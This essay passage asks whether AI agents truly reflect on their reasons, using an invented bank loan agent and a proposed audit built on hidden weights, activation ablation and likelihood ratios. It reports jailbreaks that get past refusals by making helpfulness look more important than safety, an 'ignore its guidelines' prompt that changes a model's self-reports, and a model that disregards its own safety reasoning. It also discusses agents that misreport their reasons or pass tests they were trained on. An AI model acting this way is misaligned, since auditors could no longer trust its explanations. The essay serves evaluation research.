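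In the meta-reflection task, a model repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives 1 point and the other gives none, and these values swap after every two choices. Many models stayed with an option after a win and switched after a loss. This strategy gets the first choice after each swap wrong and the second one right, so it earns about half the available points. A model that noticed the pattern could earn nearly all the points. None of the 16 models did so in 20 rounds of swaps.

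This tests whether a model can find a regularity in its environment. It doesn't test anything about reasons in the sense used here, because the model doesn't have to say why it chose an option or judge whether its reason was good. A program with the single instruction "switch after every second choice" would score almost perfectly once it had started on the right option. A model that missed the pattern could still explain that it had switched because it lost.

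In another, slightly more relevant task, models had to sort cards by shape, colour or number, and work out from feedback when the rule had changed. Their average accuracy was 80 per cent under the first rule but fell to 44 and then 26 per cent under the next two, mostly because they kept sorting by shape after it had stopped being a good reason for their choices. However, a reactive program that tried another rule after two mistakes could do better without reflecting. These models are also all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

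### When norms conflict

Finding a bad reason is harder when there are also good reasons on the other side. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that language models are not equipped to handle this when requests set helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness against each other. The philosopher W. D. Ross described a similar conflict between keeping a promise and preventing a serious accident. Both are real duties, and a person has to weigh them to decide what she ought to do, all things considered.

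According to Millière, the usual training strengthens tendencies to respond to certain kinds of request in certain ways, but doesn't teach models to weigh norms like this. When two tendencies conflict, the model follows the one that the wording of the request triggers more strongly. He calls this *shallow alignment*, and thinks it explains why people can get past a model's refusals by making helpfulness seem more important than safety.

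The bank's agent could have the same problem. Suppose its developer trains it to treat any use of postcodes as unfair. This works well until an applicant gives an address that doesn't match her credit record. The mismatch may be a sign of fraud, which makes the postcode relevant. An agent that understood why postcodes are usually a bad reason could make an exception, but one that had only learned to avoid them might ignore the mismatch.

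Millière sets four requirements for real deliberation about norms. The agent must reliably detect conflicts between norms, even in unfamiliar situations. It must assess how relevant and important each norm is in the case at hand, and settle the conflict by explicitly weighing them. Finally, it must act in line with the result. He found that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes failed this last requirement. It noted a safety concern in its reasoning trace, then disregarded that concern in its answer.

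One objection is that people also fall for manipulation. A helpful employee may give her password to a stranger who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline. Millière replies that people usually make this mistake when they are tired, hurried or upset and don't stop to think. When they do think, they can ask what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help.

This is a reasonable account of people, but a model's failures may also be lapses in an ability it has. Repeated failures show that deliberation doesn't reliably control what the model does, which matters most for safety. Fleig-Goldstein's graded approach is more useful here, because it allows for a model with a weak commitment to a norm and lets us ask which conditions break that commitment. But his criterion doesn't require a model to weigh norms, so one that refused every dangerous request out of habit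 could satisfy it.

Millière's evidence also comes from the first generation of reasoning models. He thought OpenAI's new method, *deliberative alignment*, was promising. It trains a model to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning trace, then rewards it for reasoning about them well. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. But it still failed against 28 per cent of the strongest attacks on one benchmark. Better results on such a benchmark would show that a model had become harder to manipulate. To show that it had become better at weighing reasons, researchers would also have to find that it changes its answer when the balance of reasons changes, and keeps it when only the wording changes.

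## Designing a test that a reactive system would fail

If the bank's agent refuses an applicant and then writes, "I held her postcode against her. That was unfair, and I withdraw the refusal," it may have reflected, or it may only be imitating human apologies. An auditor needs a test that the agent is likely to pass if it reflects and unlikely to pass if it doesn't.

### Where the words come from

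van Duijn and colleagues describe what they call the *gaming problem*, which they credit to Birch. Models learn from text that contains so many signs of human minds that the same signs in a model's output are no longer reliable evidence of anything.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced some of these signs to their source by counting how often certain phrases appear in the training text of two families of small models. "As an AI language model" never appears in one collection of 383 billion tokens used for the first stage of training, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in another. It appears about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations that developers chose for fine-tuning.

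The finished model's statements about itself depended heavily on the question. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. When she asked for a diary entry as itself, it nearly always described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog in the park. She concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to have it, because the people who chose the training text could not observe the model's states in either case.

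Šekrst's models had only about 1 billion parameters, and she asked them about consciousness, not their reasons. But a loan agent's explanations probably depend just as much on the letters banks have written to applicants. The explanations could still be true. As Šekrst points out, people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. We can still use what people say because it varies with their states. For example, they report more pain when a stimulus is stronger.

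She therefore requires something similar of a chatbot's report before counting it as evidence. The report must change when researchers alter an internal state without changing the prompt, and stay the same when they only reframe the question. Its "I" must also refer to the model that produced it. The researchers would have to identify the internal state without relying on the reports. Suppose they subtracted an agent's activations when it blames income from its activations when it blames the postcode, then added the difference to a new run. The agent would probably blame the postcode, but they would have learned only that something inside it produces those words.

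### A machine with every answer written down

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could hold any conversation without any intelligence. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite. A team of programmers lists every one in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds the stored conversations that match what has been typed so far, picks one at random, and types its next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha.

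Such a list would include conversations in which the machine gives a postcode as the reason for its decision, condemns the use of postcodes and reverses the decision. An auditor who saw only the transcript could not tell this machine from an agent that had reflected. Talking to it for two hours would not help her, because the programmers could write a longer list.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against such tests. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the linguistic behavior of his machine, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, reflection on reasons depends on internal processes by definition. Two agents could write the same letter even if only one had changed its decision because it judged its reason to be bad.

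Block also considers the objection that his machine is impossible. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. But the auditor isn't defining anything. She wants to know which explanation of this agent's behavior is most likely, and a list too big for the universe is not a serious candidate.

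She can also look inside the system. A model with 8 billion weights fits into about 16 gigabytes, which could not hold even a tiny fraction of the list. Similarly, Block thinks the evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea that people search a list of stored conversations.

Ruling out Block's list still leaves simpler tricks, and the auditor should worry more about these than about the list. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was only about 200 lines long, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

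### Perez and Long's proposal

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, suggest training models to report on themselves more reliably. They want to find out whether AI systems have experiences or desires, but nobody can check a model's answers about those. They would therefore start with questions that researchers can check, such as how accurately the model answers questions on some topic, whether it can process images, or which part of a text most influenced its answer. They would then test the model on kinds of question left out of the training. If it could apply new concepts to itself correctly, it might also be able to apply the concept of desire.

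A model could do well on these questions just by knowing a lot about AI. To allow for this, Perez and Long would train a second copy on facts about the outside world and on similar questions that aren't about itself. The first copy might learn to answer "What is *your* average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the second "What is *the* average accuracy on SAT math questions?" The researchers would then ask both copies whether they have desires, and compare how likely each is to say yes. If the probabilities were 60 and 20 per cent, the ratio of 3 would suggest that training in self-knowledge had made the first copy more likely to say yes, though not that its answer was right.

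They also propose ways to reduce the influence of human self-description. Developers could remove passages about feelings and consciousness from the training text, but the model would then be worse at talking to people about their feelings. Developers could instead tag these passages during training and ask the model about itself under a different tag. When people rate the model's answers, developers could discard any in which it describes such states, so that the ratings don't favor one description over another.

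Perez and Long would then check whether slightly different versions of the model agree, and whether the model's reports stay the same when researchers reword the question or argue against its answers. Someone with a stubbed toe won't be talked out of believing that it hurts. But a model may also keep giving an answer because its developers trained it to, so resistance to argument is weak evidence by itself.

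Finally, researchers could look for an internal state that helps cause the report. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that altering models' activations along certain directions changed the numerical ratings they gave themselves. How much we can learn from this depends on how the researchers chose the directions, for the reason Šekrst gives.

Training could also change the states that researchers want to learn about. For example, rewarding a chatbot both for being truthful and for saying it has preferences might give it preferences. Perez and Long point out that some answers would still be informative. If training could create a preference but not remove one, and the trained model still denies having one, the original model probably didn't have one either.

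The auditor has an easier task than Perez and Long because she can check whether a postcode affected a decision. She doesn't have to hope that a model trained on questions with known answers will also be right when the answers are unknown.

### A test for the loan agent

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer makes 60 copies of the loan agent and fine-tunes them on decisions that follow a scoring rule:

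$$\text{score} = \text{income points} - \text{debt points} + wN$$

$N$ is 1 if the applicant lives north of the river and 0 otherwise. The rule approves anyone who scores at least 60. The developer randomly assigns 20 of the copies a hidden weight $w$ of −20, another 20 a weight of 0, and the rest a weight of +20. The training examples contain forms and decisions but not the rule.

A northern applicant might get 80 points for income and lose 15 for debt. A copy with a weight of −20 gives him 45 and refuses the loan, but a copy with a weight of 0 gives him 65 and approves it. As with the invented shoppers described earlier, an agent can't guess a random weight from common sense. The copies with a weight of 0 catch an agent that always says it used postcodes. The test would be better still if the developer also chose the item on the form at random, so that nobody could prepare the agent for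 questions about postcodes.

The auditor first checks that each copy has learned its weight, by changing the postcodes on new forms and seeing which decisions change. Then she starts a fresh conversation for each report, so that the agent can't look back at its other decisions. She gives it a form, lets it decide, and asks whether each item on the form counted for the applicant, against him or not at all. She asks about every item so that the question doesn't point to the postcode.

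For these reports, she uses forms on which all the copies make the same decision. A northern applicant who would have 35 points without the postcode ends up with 15, 35 or 55, depending on the copy. All three scores are too low for approval, so the refusal doesn't reveal the weight. She also gives the same forms and decisions to an outsider, a copy of the original agent that never learned any of the weights, and asks it how the postcode counted. If the outsider answers as accurately as the agent, the agent's report is no evidence that it introspected.

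Next, she changes the cause of the decision without changing the text. She looks for a pattern in the agent's activations that makes its decisions depend on the postcode. As Šekrst advises, she finds it using only the agent's decisions, not its explanations. She removes this pattern while the agent reads a form, decides and answers her question. The form still has a northern postcode and the agent still refuses the loan, but the postcode no longer affects the decision. If the agent is reporting the postcode's influence, it should now say that the postcode made no difference.

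As a control, the auditor repeats the whole procedure with scrambled postcodes, removes a pattern of the same strength, and subtracts the effect of removing it, as in Eftekharizadeh's specificity formula. She also tries to disturb the agent through the prompt alone, as in the "gaslight" test.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows why comparisons like these matter. The researchers injected patterns for pain into models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using several strengths and several wordings of the question. In 35 of 36 combinations, the models never said that they detected pain. In the remaining one, a Llama model did so in 4 of 120 trials, but this is little evidence of introspection because it also named pain in 3 of 120 trials when it had only the text to go on.

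In the last part of the test, the auditor tells the agent that where people live has no bearing on whether they repay, and shows it supporting figures. She then gives it new pairs of forms that differ only in postcode, and uses its decisions to estimate the weight it gives to postcode. If the agent promises to ignore postcodes but the weight is still −20, it has changed only what it says about them.

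The right response is different for each group of copies. Those with a weight of −20 should stop penalising northern applicants, those with a weight of +20 should stop favouring them, and those with a weight of 0 should change nothing. An agent that reacts to any complaint about postcodes by approving more northern applicants will improve decisions in the first group and worsen them in the other two.

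The auditor also needs to know whether the agent judged her argument or just obeyed it. She can give it an equally confident but bad argument that income doesn't matter. An agent that is answerable for its judgements, in Rousse's sense, should reject it. An agent might also ignore postcodes when asked without knowing that it had ever used them. To test for this, she can block the internal state that carries the agent's report of the postcode's influence. If the agent then stops correcting its decisions, the correction depended on knowing what had influenced them.

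### One pattern of reflection and three imitations

The table shows invented results for four kinds of agent. Every row except the first uses only copies with a weight of −20 or +20.

| | Reflects | Guesses from common sense | Has a stored self-description | Senses anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports about the postcode, out of 100 (outsider: 34) | 80 | 34 | 80 | 53 |
| Reports that change when the auditor removes the postcode's influence, out of 100 | 72 | 4 | 5 | 55 |
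| Reports that change after the matched control, out of 100 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 52 |
| Average size of the weight after the objection (20 before) | 4 | 19 | 5 | 18 |

The agent that guesses from common sense says that postcodes made no difference, because banks aren't supposed to use them. That answer is correct for about a third of the copies, so the agent does no better than the outsider. When the auditor objects to postcodes, the agent agrees with her and carries on as before. Real models may often guess this way, since *Strangers to Themselves* found that even the most advanced models' self-descriptions were mostly generic.

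The agent with a stored self-description is harder to catch. Fine-tuning taught it both to mark down northern applicants and to say that it does, as may have happened with the shoppers that Plunkett and colleagues invented. It can correct its decisions after the auditor objects, as a loan officer can allow for a bias she knows about only because a colleague told her. But it continues to cite the postcode as a reason after the postcode has stopped influencing its decisions.

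The third imitator detects that something unusual happens when it reads a northern postcode and guesses that the postcode counted against the applicant, which lets it beat the outsider. Its reports also change when the auditor removes the postcode's influence. This would look impressive without the control, in which she removes a pattern unrelated to postcodes and the reports change almost as often.

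### How far each result should move a doubter

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favors one explanation over another:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the agent reflects})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{the agent only imitates reflection})}$$

A doubter updates her opinion by multiplying the odds she gave to reflection before the test by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the result should not change her opinion.

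The next table gives invented probabilities that each kind of agent would pass each part of the test. To pass the second part, an agent must change its reports much more often after the auditor removes the postcode's influence than after the control.

| Result | Reflects | Guesses from common sense | Has a stored self-description | Senses anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are more accurate than the outsider's | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
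| Reports follow the postcode's influence | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weight shrinks on new cases | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the agent reflects, and that otherwise it is guessing from common sense. If the agent beats the outsider, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. The odds become 16 to 19, so she should raise her estimate to about 46 per cent. If the agent's reports also follow the postcode's influence, she multiplies the odds by another 12, which raises the chance to about 91 per cent.

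Another doubter also starts at 5 per cent but suspects a stored self-description. The same win over the outsider shouldn't change his estimate, because an agent with a stored self-description was just as likely to win. The second result should raise his estimate to about 39 per cent. The third should leave it there, even though a change in the agent's decisions may seem the most convincing result. Someone who isn't sure which imitation to suspect will end up mostly suspecting a stored self-description, because two of the three results don't count against it.

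It would be a mistake to multiply the ratios for results that share a flaw. Suppose the auditor rewords her question five times and the agent beats the outsider every time. The first doubter might multiply 16 by itself five times and get a ratio of more than a million. But perhaps there is a 4 per cent chance that something in the fine-tuning gave the answer away, for example because the developer left notes about the hidden weight in the training files. An agent that doesn't reflect would then pass under every wording. If it would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing once is about 5 per cent, as in the table, but its chance of passing five times is still about 4 per cent. If a reflecting agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing under all five wordings, the ratio is

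$$\frac{0.80}{0.04} = 20$$

The four extra wordings raise the ratio only from 16 to 20, and a thousand more would barely raise it further. Using 60 copies doesn't help either if the same notes were in all their training files.

The first doubter could fairly multiply 16 by 12 because the second result doesn't share this flaw. An agent that had learned the postcode's weight from the notes would keep reporting that weight after the auditor removed the postcode's influence, so it would fail the second part as often as an agent that had never seen the notes. The auditor therefore learns more from a test that can go wrong in a different way than from repeating one that has already worked.

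### What an agent could pass or fail without showing

A developer can train an agent to pass any fixed test. Researchers trained a Qwen model to detect changes to its activations, and it detected 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues, who cite this work, point out that such training may build a mechanism for that one task rather than reveal a general ability. If the bank's developer trained the agent on this test, the agent might learn to report the influence of postcodes and nothing else. The auditor should therefore reserve some items on the form that the developer never trains on.

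An agent that passed the test without such training might still not represent its states as its own, just as the engineer's rule described earlier could report altered activations without representing them. The agent might also fail to notice a bias from its original training, which could work differently from a weight that someone added recently. Passing would also not show that the agent reflects without being asked, or that it has any experience when it reflects.

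A failure could also mislead the auditor. She might have removed the wrong pattern, or only part of the right one. Or the agent might know about the postcode's influence but deny it because its developers trained it never to admit to using postcodes. Perez and Long give the example of a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". Its contradictory statements are useless as evidence, but they don't show that it feels no pain.

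With the invented probabilities, an agent that reflects would fail the second part 40 per cent of the time, and one with a stored self-description would fail it 95 per cent of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.42. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the agent reflects should lower her estimate only to about 30 per cent. If the agent has only a billion parameters, a failure is even weaker evidence about machines in general, because, as Šekrst notes, a model of that size might be too small to have the ability.
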